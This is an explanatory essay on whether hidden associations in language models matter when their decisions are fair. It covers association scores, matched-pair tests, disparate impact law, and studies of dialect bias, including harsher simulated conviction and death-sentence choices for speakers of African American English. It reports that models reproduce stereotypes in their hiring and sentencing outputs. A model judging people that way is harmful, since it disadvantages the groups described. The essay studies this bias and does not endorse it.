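# Whether hidden associations in language models matter when their decisions are fair

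## What associations and decisions are, and how each is measured

Researchers test language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, for social bias by measuring their associations and decisions. An association is a model's tendency to pair a group with a trait, role or value, which tests measure either by asking for pairings or indirectly. A decision is an output that someone could act on, such as a recommendation to hire. Suppose a model is given a shuffled list of words and told to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one, and it writes "Julia" after every wedding word and "Ben" after every office word. An employer then gives the same model two job applications that are identical except for the name, and it scores them equally. The question is whether the model's association is a problem when its scores are equal.

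The example is invented. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried these two names on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, and the model also tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. But other models combine strong associations with even-handed decisions, and people who accept all the measurements still disagree about what they mean.

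### Why open answers and word pairings can differ

A language model computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. A chat system writes its answer by repeatedly choosing a continuation and adding it to the text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of human writing. If writers mention weddings near women's names more often than near men's, a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the pattern, even if no writer states the stereotype as a claim.

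A model with only this training continues a bigoted text as readily as a polite one, so developers add preference tuning. They collect several answers to the same prompt, ask people or another AI model which is better, and train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the judgements to train a separate scoring program, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues had gone through RLHF.

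Tuning works on outputs, and presumably works best on prompts like those the judges saw. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees when asked whether women are bad at managing people, and a judge would mark down any other answer. But a request to sort fourteen words between two names does not look like a question about women. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues got refusals in about 20% of their decision prompts and none of their word-pairing prompts. A covert association is one that shows up in indirect tests but not when someone asks openly about the group.

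That account of the cause is a plausible guess. Bai and colleagues offer only hypotheses about the mechanism, and one is that tuning contributes to the bias. Human judges compare answers side by side, and training on these comparisons may have strengthened bias in comparative choices. There is also no sharp line between asking openly and asking indirectly. GPT-4 mostly found no bias when Bai and colleagues told it to check its own responses. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) followed the word-pairing task with a prompt to reconsider, and ChatGPT pointed out the bias at once.

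### Three levels of measurement

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) distinguishes three things a test can measure. It uses Chilean surnames, some of which cluster in Santiago's wealthy neighbourhoods.

- **Forced association.** The model has to spread exactly 100 probability points over a ranked set of outcomes, such as how prestigious a university a person with a given surname attended. It cannot decline. The score compares the high-status points that go to ten elite surnames with those that go to ten common ones, and ten rare surnames serve as a check that the model is not merely reacting to unusual names.
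- **Inference when declining is allowed.** The questions cover the same ground, but the model may answer that a surname alone is not enough to go on.
- **Effect on a decision.** The model scores invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate comes with four kinds of legitimate evidence, and only the name changes between versions.

A model's result at one level does not determine its result at the next. Qwen 3.7 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave elite surnames 36.85 more high-status points than common surnames under the forced test, but when allowed to decline, it declined every time. Its decision scores were 0.54 points higher for candidates with elite names than for the same candidates with common names. That is 0.031 standard deviations, below the 0.10 that Abdullah X had set in advance as the smallest difference that would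 matter. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had a forced gap of 62.10 points and inferred status from every elite surname even when free to decline, yet its decision scores differed by a hundredth of a point. The figures for any one model should be treated with some caution, because this is a single-author preprint and the planned repeat runs were cancelled after the project overran its budget, but the separation between levels does not depend on those figures.

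Some of what researchers call implicit bias falls between association and decision. Besides word association and decision-making, the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) lists generated text, such as the adjectives in a story or the way a model describes a character. The model writes this text without being forced to pair words, and the text doesn't determine an outcome such as who gets a job.

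### Working out an association score

An association score is a number for the strength of an association. Bai and colleagues adapted theirs from the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words into categories. Their version has no clock. The prompt lists words of two kinds in equal number and random order, and the model writes one of two names after each word. With N(Julia, wedding) as the number of wedding words that the model pairs with Julia, and so on, the formula is:

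score = N(Julia, wedding) / (N(Julia, wedding) + N(Julia, office)) + N(Ben, office) / (N(Ben, wedding) + N(Ben, office)) − 1

Each fraction is the share of a name's words that fit the stereotype. If half of each name's words fit, the score is 0. The score is 1 if all the words fit the stereotype and −1 if they all fit its reverse.

If there are seven wedding words and seven office words, and Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. Bai and colleagues give a milder example in which Julia gets three of the wedding words and Ben gets six of the office words, so the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

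The calculation in the milder case differs slightly from the paper's formula. It divides by the seven words of each kind, whereas the formula divides by the number of words each name received. Julia received four words, three about weddings and one about the office, and Ben received ten, six about the office and four about weddings. The formula therefore gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods agree whenever each name gets half the list, as in a GPT-4 reply that sorted school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven arts subjects went to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", so both methods give 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. If a model writes "Julia" after all fourteen words, dividing by seven gives a score of 0, but the formula gives no score because it would require dividing zero by zero.

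A single reply is weak evidence, so Bai and colleagues reworded the prompts, shuffled the words and averaged over many runs. Even after averaging, a high score shows that the model consistently favored one name for each kind of word, but not how strongly, because the model has to choose one name each time. For example, suppose "Julia" is only slightly more probable than "Ben" after each wedding word, and "Ben" is only slightly more probable than "Julia" after each office word. If the model always prints the more probable name, it still scores 1.

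Other association scores avoid the forced reply. Some test whether the model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the groups exchanged. Others use the model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, and measure whether a name lies closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. Companies often keep those vectors private, so Bai and colleagues built a test that uses only outputs. Across prompts, their GPT-4 scores correlated only moderately (0.36) with scores from the vectors of other OpenAI models, so two studies that both report "association" may not have measured quite the same thing.

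### The matched-pair test

A matched-pair test changes only the cue to group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. The design predates language models. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races and counted the replies.

The decision gap is the difference in a model's decisions about two people who differ only in the group they appear to belong to. Suppose we make two copies of each of 100 job applications, one from Julia and one from Ben, and submit all 200 separately to a language model, asking each time whether to recommend the applicant. If the model recommends Julia 50 times in 100 and Ben 50 times in 100, the decision gap is 50/100 − 50/100 = 0. The same model may have an association score of 1. Both results are possible because the model had only the names to use in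 the word list, while an application also contains qualifications.

A gap of zero in a sample does not show that the true gap is zero. With 100 answers for each name, treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction. Abdullah X uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap larger than a margin fixed beforehand. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had no detectable gap in favour of elite names but still failed the test because the estimates were too imprecise.

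Measured bias also depends on the form of the question. Bai and colleagues had the model divide two tasks between two people and counted the share of stereotyped assignments, where one half is neutral. GPT-4 was less biased when they asked for a yes or no about one person at a time. A finding that a model's decisions are equal therefore applies to the kind of decision tested.

### What "fair decisions" may mean

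Under one meaning, a decision is fair if it stays the same when the group cue is swapped. The tally of 50 and 50 does not show this. Half of the 100 applications might be for clerical posts and half for technical ones, and the model might recommend Julia for all the clerical posts and Ben for all the technical ones. Every answer would then change with the name, but the gap between the totals would still be zero. A careful test compares the answers within each pair as well as the totals.

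The other meaning is equal results across groups, which swapping names cannot test. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Changing the name on a shorter person's application from Julia to Ben would not change the rejection, but the rule excludes far more women than men. As a rough threshold, US employment regulations say a group's selection rate should generally be at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group. If a system recommended 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio would be 70%, which is below that threshold.

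American law has a name for the wrong that corresponds to each meaning. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of group membership. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that proof of motive is critical, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. Under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, race, sex or another listed trait need only be "a motivating factor" among others. Motive is an awkward idea to apply to a program, but a matched-pair test can at least establish cause. If only the name changed, any difference beyond chance came from the name.

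Disparate impact is what the height rule produces: a rule or system leaves one group with worse results, whatever its intent. The disparity alone does not make the rule illegal. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the people challenging it must show that this particular practice causes a substantial disparity. The employer can answer that the job requires it, for instance because workers have to reach the top shelves, and the challengers can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools. (Federal agencies have been under orders since 2025 to give such cases low priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.)

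The two standards can conflict. An employer whose hiring test passes fewer women could even out the results by setting a lower pass mark for women, but that would treat applicants differently because of their sex, which Title VII forbids.

### Two kinds of harm

Discrimination law concerns what people receive, but much of a language model's output neither gives anyone anything nor denies it to them. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a review of 146 papers on bias in language technology, therefore uses a broader division from earlier work. Allocative harm (the paper uses "allocational") is harm from being denied a job, a loan, a service or some other good. Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. A standard example, repeated in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), is an image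 search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The search doesn't deny anyone a job, but it may shape what people believe about who doctors are.

Researchers have not always distinguished associations from decisions. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers they reviewed cited allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and speculated about the effect on decisions such as résumé screening.

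Representational harm also needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does from the effect in the world. It defines stereotyping as presenting a group's members as sharing a trait that sets them apart from others and marks them as genuine members. The trait may be flattering. Demeaning lowers a group's standing without making the trait a mark of membership. Erasure denies or flattens real differences, as in the claim that bisexuality does not exist. The harm occurs when such an output entrenches an unjust ranking of groups. Corvi and colleagues hold that this happens as soon as the system produces the output, before any reader has changed a belief.

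According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on how to test language models, representational harms often contribute to allocative ones and can also do damage themselves. Both claims are disputed, which leads to three answers to the question about Julia and Ben. On the outcome view, only unequal decisions in actual use count as unfair, so a model that scores the two applications equally has done nothing unfair. On the predictor view, the word pairings matter because they indicate a risk of unequal decisions in untested situations. On the representational view, the pairings can do harm even if the model's decisions are always equal.

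## The case that only unequal decisions count as harm

The outcome view has a strong and a moderate form. The strong claim is that an association harms nobody unless it leads to an unequal outcome. The moderate claim is that anyone who says a model discriminates needs evidence from measuring its decisions. Someone can accept the moderate claim and still think stereotyped bedtime stories are bad for children, as long as they don't treat the stories as proof of discrimination in hiring.

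The researchers whose results most favour the outcome view make only the moderate claim. Abdullah X writes that representational harm can still matter, but that a claim of harm "has to match the measurement". Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, treat associations and fairness as separate issues, but still see reducing associations as a way to keep models from writing stereotyped text. Even Bai and colleagues, who found hidden associations in all eight models they tested, call these associations "primarily a concern if they affect the actual decisions that these systems make".

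Four arguments support the outcome view, though most of them reach only the moderate claim.

### Unfairness needs a victim

1. A person suffers unfairness only if someone or something treats them worse than others without good reason.
2. If a model's associations never change a decision, nobody gets worse treatment because of them.
3. Therefore those associations are not unfair to anyone.

This argument is attractive because under it a critic must identify someone who was harmed. Julia got the same score as Ben, so she lost no interview and no pay. We would not normally discipline a manager for holding a stereotype that had never affected how he treated his staff, and it is hard to see why a program should face a stricter standard.

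The words "without good reason" matter, because some unequal decisions are fair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing store that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. Under American law, the store may ban a baseball cap but must reasonably accommodate a hijab. A model that advised the store to treat both the same way would be wrong. Yet in 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, equal treatment of groups was the ideal. So a decision gap does not establish harm by itself either, and someone still has to judge the reason for it.

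The argument also does not establish the strong claim, which is about harm and not only about unfair treatment. That would require a further premise, that a group is harmed only when its members receive less of something. Nothing in the argument supports this premise, and people who think a demeaning output can hurt its readers reject it.

### Knowing a stereotype and using it

Suppose an employer asks a model to check a job advertisement that calls for "a bubbly girl to brighten up the office". The model can flag the phrase only if it has picked up the association between women and decorative office roles. In this limited sense a model knows a stereotype if it can produce the pairing when a task calls for it. It uses the stereotype if the pairing changes how it treats a person. Abdullah X draws the same distinction, which yields an argument:

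1. A model cannot detect stereotypes without the associations that make them up.
2. People want models that can detect stereotypes.
3. A model can have an association without using it against anyone.
4. Therefore an association is not a defect in itself, though its use may be.

Wang and colleagues built test questions that depend on this kind of knowledge. They started from an existing question in which two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and someone asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Their version asks which person it would be more harmful to make this assumption about, and the intended answer is the man in the wheelchair, because the assumption matches a stereotype. A model with no association between wheelchairs and incapacity would have no basis for choosing. A model's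 score is the share of these questions on which it picks the right group, so random guessing among the three options scores one third. The test also includes questions where the groups deserve the same answer, so that a model can't do well by always treating groups differently. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire by making a model less able to recognise differences that matter.

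Bai and colleagues agree that a model with no associations may be undesirable, since it could be "race-blind" and unable to detect stereotypes. (This is not quite independent support, as Angelina Wang worked on both papers.)

The argument proves less than it seems to. To detect a stereotype, a model has to produce the pairing when the task is about stereotypes, but the word-pairing task is only to write a name after each word. A model could in principle explain the stereotype about women and weddings on request and still divide the wedding words evenly between Julia and Ben. The value of detection therefore doesn't excuse every pairing that a test finds. The third premise is also only that a model *can* keep knowledge and use separate, and we would have to measure whether a given model does.

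### What a score can support

1. A measurement supports a claim about what it measures, or about something that researchers have shown it tracks.
2. An association score does not measure decisions, and researchers have not shown that it tracks them reliably.
3. Therefore an association score alone does not support a claim that a model's decisions discriminate.

This is the best argument for the moderate claim, and it doesn't depend on a theory of harm. Abdullah X, whose study of Chilean surnames found large associations but mostly negligible decision gaps, writes that a strong measurement at one level "gives no automatic license for a claim at another". The second premise is the most open to dispute, because Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word pairings and decisions did correlate when a single prompt asked for both.

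The same reasoning limits what people can claim from a good result. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports stereotype scores for several tasks, with higher scores meaning more stereotyping. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on a question-answering task and 0.910 on a decision-making task. A developer who looked only at the question-answering score would have missed the stereotyping in the model's decisions.

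### The four groups of Cabello and colleagues

Cabello and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a system could be full of hostile associations and yet fair. They call a system fair if it works equally well for users from different groups.

Imagine a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners who speak a language of seven words. They use four of the words, "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern", to express something negative. Of the other three words, one is negative, one positive and one neutral. Each group uses each of these three words a quarter of the time, and uses the word for one other group the remaining quarter. Northerners use "eastern", easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern".

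A simple classifier trained on this speech to label messages as negative, positive or neutral will learn to treat all four group names as negative, so it will have a hostile association with every group. But it will also label everyone's messages correctly, because the names do signal complaints in this language. It therefore performs equally well for every group, even though its associations are as strong as they could be.

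Suppose a developer wants to be fairer to northerners and removes the negative association from "northern", so that the word no longer points to any label. Northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word. Southerners lose, because it made up a quarter of their speech. If messages are one word long and the classifier picks a label at random when it has no evidence, its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to about 83% (75% plus a third of the remaining 25%), while accuracy for the other groups stays at 100%. The developer has removed an association and created an unfairness. (The size of the damage depends on the classifier. If it fell back on the most common label, which here is "negative", it would still be right.)

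Removing the association would have helped northerners only if they used the word "northern" more often or differently than other people. Cabello and colleagues call this the In-Group Affinity Assumption and argue from social research that it is mostly false. One study they cite found that Democrats on Twitter mention Donald Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do. The main exception is slurs that the target group has reclaimed.

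Cabello and colleagues then looked for a link between associations and fairness in 13 real models from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families. These are earlier models, built to fill in missing words and not to hold conversations, so the results are only of historical interest for chat systems. The researchers measured associations with three scores that compare how strongly a model links male and female words to 60 occupations. They measured fairness with sentences that had a missing word, such as one about a man named Cal who has waited three hours, whined and started to do something. Men and women had already filled in the blanks, and the researchers checked whether each model's guesses matched the men's answers more often than the women's.

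They found no consistent relationship. The smaller RoBERTa model was among the most biased on one association score, but had the smallest gap between men and women on one fairness measure and the second smallest on the other. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The three association scores often disagreed about which models were more biased, and the paper reports the direction of each correlation but not its size. Ignoring sign, their published figures for that association score and the gap in first guesses have a correlation of about −0.04. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

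The more serious limit is the definition of fairness. Cabello and colleagues ask whether a system works well for the people who *write* the text, but in hiring, the person at risk is the one the text *describes*. If an employer used the imaginary classifier to rate references, and a reference called an applicant "northern", the negative association would count directly against that applicant. The thought experiment shows that associations and one kind of fairness can be independent, but not that they are independent in Julia's case.

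### Lower scores, same decisions

1. The point of reducing bias is to stop people from getting worse treatment.
2. Lowering a model's association scores can leave its decisions unchanged.
3. Therefore developers should measure and correct the decisions, and not treat a lower association score as success.

The evidence for the second premise again comes from earlier models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa, a model that developers fine-tune for a particular job by training it further on labelled examples. One job was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they adjusted the model's word vectors to weaken its associations between pronouns and occupations. The association scores fell, but the fine-tuned model's errors hardly changed. It was still 1.3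 times more likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" than one whose biography had used "she".

A developer who watched only the association score would have reported progress. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) warn that relying on such scores can create a false sense of security, and they urge researchers to measure bias in applications.

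But the premise is only about what can happen, and there is evidence on the other side. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) covers four tasks, including hate speech detection and occupation prediction. The researchers gave the model extra training to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it for its final task without further bias mitigation, and reported that the benefit could carry over. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction, since extra training may overwrite what a model has learned in a way that adjusting its word vectors does not. Working closer to the decision did not guarantee success either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data so that each occupation had as many women's biographies as men's, the gaps stayed much the same.

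### Decisions that nobody has tested

The hardest objection to the outcome view is that nobody can observe all of a model's decisions in advance. Bai and colleagues raise this objection, noting that it is hard to list every way decisions might be biased, and their results illustrate it. On an existing set of 70 yes-or-no decision questions, GPT-4 treated groups almost identically, so anyone who tested only those questions would have judged it fair. But when they asked it to match two candidates with two jobs, it tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post and the Black candidate for the secretarial one.

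More testing helps, but the number of answers needed grows quickly. A developer who wants to check 50 kinds of decision for ten pairs of groups in five languages needs 2,500 tests. Reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 answers for each of the two names in a test, or 24 million in all. Customers will still write prompts that the developer never thought of.

A defender of the outcome view can reply that no one has to test everything. An employer makes a few kinds of decision and can test those with its own prompts and realistic applications. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) recommends such tests, based on realistic use and tangible effects. It compared abstract tests of gender and occupation with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one looked least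 biased on every abstract test. On the writing tasks, however, it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and bias measure. A model picked at random would be least biased in three on average.

Lum and colleagues also found that results on one writing task did little to predict results on the others. These tasks don't decide who gets something, so the finding may not extend to jobs and loans. If it does, every new use needs its own test, which makes the defender's remedy more work but also more necessary.

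The other part of the reply is that an employer can monitor the system while it is running, by comparing selection rates across groups and running matched-pair tests on a sample of real applications. This would catch unequal decisions on prompts that no tester had imagined, but only after some applicants had lost out. A small employer might not see enough applications to notice a disparity.

The objection concerns what to do before evidence about a model's decisions is available. It doesn't change the account of unfairness, since an unequal decision is unfair whether or not anyone detects it. A developer about to release a model cannot monitor uses that haven't begun, and has to choose which decisions to test first. Bai and colleagues propose word-association scores as a "first indicator" for this purpose. Someone who holds the moderate claim can accept the proposal, provided the scores predict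 which decisions turn out to be unequal.

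## The case that hidden associations warn of unequal treatment to come

On the predictor view, association scores help a developer guess where unequal decisions will turn up among the uses that nobody has tested. Someone who holds this view can agree that only unequal decisions are unfair. An association matters to them in the way high blood pressure matters to a doctor, who worries about it because it makes a stroke more likely. The argument runs as follows:

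1. People will give a general-purpose model far more kinds of prompt than anyone can test.
2. A fair test result covers only the prompts tried and others much like them.
3. An association is a standing tendency of the model, and a new prompt may bring it out.
4. Therefore an association is evidence that some untested decisions will be unequal.

Testers tend to reuse well-known tests, and developers know which ones they are. Fair results on those tests are weaker evidence about other prompts than fair results on a random sample from real use would be. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, whose work on dialect is the best-known case for the predictor view, compares the developers' approach to whack-a-mole and says "they've just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for". If she is right, equal scores on a famous test may be little guide to how a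 model handles a prompt that no critic has tried.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that a hidden association is a standing tendency. This is plausible because a model uses the same internal numbers to produce all its outputs. If those numbers make "lazy" a more probable description of one group, the model also uses them when it ranks applicants. But the applicants' qualifications may still determine the ranking. The premise is only that a new prompt *may* bring the association out, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often that happens.

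### The dialect study

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English (AAE), a dialect whose grammar includes an unchanging "be" for things that happen habitually. They adapted an old technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets.

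They had 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standardized American English (SAE). One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "am" in place of "be". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and looked up the probability of various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. For each adjective, they calculated:

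association score = average over all pairs of log [ P(adjective after the AAE text) / P(adjective after the SAE text) ]

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the SAE version, for example, the ratio would be 2 and its natural logarithm 0.69. Equal probabilities would give a score of 0, and a negative score would mean the model links the word more with SAE.

Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, since real applicants' messages differ in more than dialect. They found that the matched and unrelated tweets gave consistent results overall, and pooled them. The pooled figures may therefore reflect some differences in what people wrote about as well as in dialect.

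Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which American students chose words to describe various ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English most strongly with five adjectives, three of which ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Based on ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2, the models' covert associations were less favourable than the views recorded in any of the student studies.

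When the prompt named Black people, the top adjectives for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, including "brilliant", but they were all negative when the prompt contained only a text in African American English. Someone who tested these two models by asking about race would have missed the negative associations.

### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so an occupation was typically about 4.5% less probable after a text in AAE. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with AAE, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. Across occupations, prestige was 0.78 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 9, for each increase of 0.1 in the association with AAE. The association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

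The paper describes this as models assigning less prestigious jobs to speakers of AAE. But the researchers used the same procedure as for the adjectives, so by this report's definitions the result is another association, this time between AAE and certain jobs. It does not show what the model would do with two applications for the same job.

The criminal trial experiments come closer to testing decisions. In one, the prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two outcomes, adjusted them for the model's general tendency to favour either word, and counted the more probable one as the decision.

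| Decision | Text in AAE | Text in SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

The gap in convictions held for all four models that could be tested. T5 could not be tested because its vocabulary lacks the words "acquitted" and "convicted". The gap in death sentences held for every model except T5, where one of the four sizes was the exception.

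These decisions are hypothetical and strange, since the texts were ordinary tweets with no bearing on any crime. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out real evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, and they oppose using language models to judge defendants. But when a prompt contains only a tweet, the model has to base its verdict on that tweet. Dialect might have much less influence, or none, if the model also had a case file with witness statements and fingerprints.

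All five models in the study had negative covert associations, and they generally gave harsher verdicts to speakers of AAE. This is what we'd expect if associations lead to unequal decisions. But the study had no models without the associations, so we can't tell whether such models would have been fairer, as the predictor view implies.

### Why tuning may hide the problem

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback. The average favourability of the adjectives openly tied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert associations moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. They suggest that the covert associations persisted because common datasets of human preferences have no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They worry that developers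 will mistake improving answers about race for a sign that the problem is solved.

This strengthens the argument from untested prompts. If tuning changes only a model's answers to obvious questions, those answers become a worse guide to how it answers other questions. But the comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest change. It also relied on two commercial models that other people had trained.

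In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by tuning Meta's Llama 3 8B themselves with three preference methods and measuring its associations before and after. The covert pattern barely changed under any of the methods, while the overt associations changed more easily. Using preference data translated into AAE did not change the overall pattern either. The researchers updated only a small set of added parameters, so heavier training might have had more effect. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3, which had much more training, did have a flatter covert pattern, but it linked most traits, good and bad, more strongly with SAE.

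Llama 3's initial associations also differed from those of the older models. It associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and SAE with the neutral ones in between. Covert associations therefore persist in a newer model, but they are no longer uniformly negative. A developer who saw this pattern would find it hard to say which group to worry about.

### Newer models

The newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Similar studies of newer models, several of them from 2025 and 2026, broadly confirm that dialect affects how models judge people.

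*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing association and decision together. The researchers asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, to compare two writers, one using standard German and the other a regional dialect such as Bavarian. In the association task, the model assigned adjectives to the writers, and the researchers scored the result with Bai and colleagues' formula. In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of both writers and then made a recommendation, such as which of them should visit a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers.

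When GPT-5 Mini was given only the writing, it scored 1.0, the highest possible score, for associating dialect with being uneducated. Its decision score for the same trait was 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so about 95% of its recommendations followed the stereotype. Across all models, traits and ways of presenting the writers, 113 of 120 association results and 117 of 120 decision results showed significant bias.

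Friendliness was the exception. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions generally followed this view. But in 9 of the 20 association results for this trait, the model linked dialect speakers significantly with *unfriendly* words. A developer who used those associations to predict the decisions would have got the direction wrong.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He asked them yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. In one experiment he changed only the name in a text, and in another he rewrote the text in AAE but kept its content.

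Dialect had a large effect on hireability. On average, the share of "yes" answers was about 31 percentage points lower for AAE, and it was lower in all 19 models. Names had a small effect in the other direction, with the models rating people with Black names as hireable 3 points more often, on average, than people with white names. Yet 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points.

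Both sides can use this result. An auditor who only swapped names would have found no disadvantage for Black applicants and missed the large penalty for dialect, which fits the argument from untested prompts. But the unfavourable ratings of people with Black names went together with favourable hiring ratings. Törnberg suspects that developers had overcorrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit, though he did not test this. If he is right, an association may fail to predict the decisions that developers have worked on but still predict others. He also measured hireability as a yes-or-no label on a short text, with no vacancy and no competing applicants.

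There is more direct evidence that a change of format can bring out an association. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences were often small to moderate. When the models rated both versions together, the differences mostly grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. The ratings concerned traits like articulateness, so they are evidence about how associations vary, not about decisions. Prompts can also reduce differences. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports equal results for both dialects on a choice between software engineering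 and a janitor's job when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Hofmann and colleagues found that models looked much better when a prompt named the group openly, but newer studies found otherwise. Bui and colleagues found that naming the German dialect usually increased bias, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for AAE when two of their models compared tweets side by side. Perhaps tuning has taught models to be careful about race but not about dialect labels. If so, some of this bias is not hidden, and a tester could find it by asking.

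### If every model has associations

The main objection to the view that hidden associations predict unequal treatment is that nearly every model has them. Bai and colleagues found them in all eight of the models they tested, and Hofmann and colleagues in all five of theirs. Finding them in a model therefore does little to predict whether it will treat people unequally, even if every model that does so has them.

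In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) measured how ten models associated dialects with adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" and "messy". When the prompt was about choosing a roommate, all ten linked AAE with more negative adjectives than SAE. As a check, they also replaced the dialect text with trivial preferences, comparing, for example, a person who likes red with a person who likes blue. These preferences shifted the scores too, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger. A test that counted every score above zero as a warning would presumably flag trivial preferences as well.

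Abdullah and Orji reply that the pattern matters more than the size. The words whose probability rose most included "shady" and "unstable" after texts in AAE, and "corrupt" and "foreign" after texts in Nigerian Pidgin. Their reply is reasonable, and it suggests that a profile of particular traits may be more useful than one overall number. But the pattern isn't always consistent, since "dirty" and "clean" both became more probable after texts in AAE. They measured only probabilities, so their study doesn't show whether any of these patterns would appear in decisions about tenants.

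Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 untested uses and 200 of them (20%) have a decision gap. An association test flags 160 of those 200 (80%). The usefulness of a warning then depends on how many of the 800 fair uses the test also flags.

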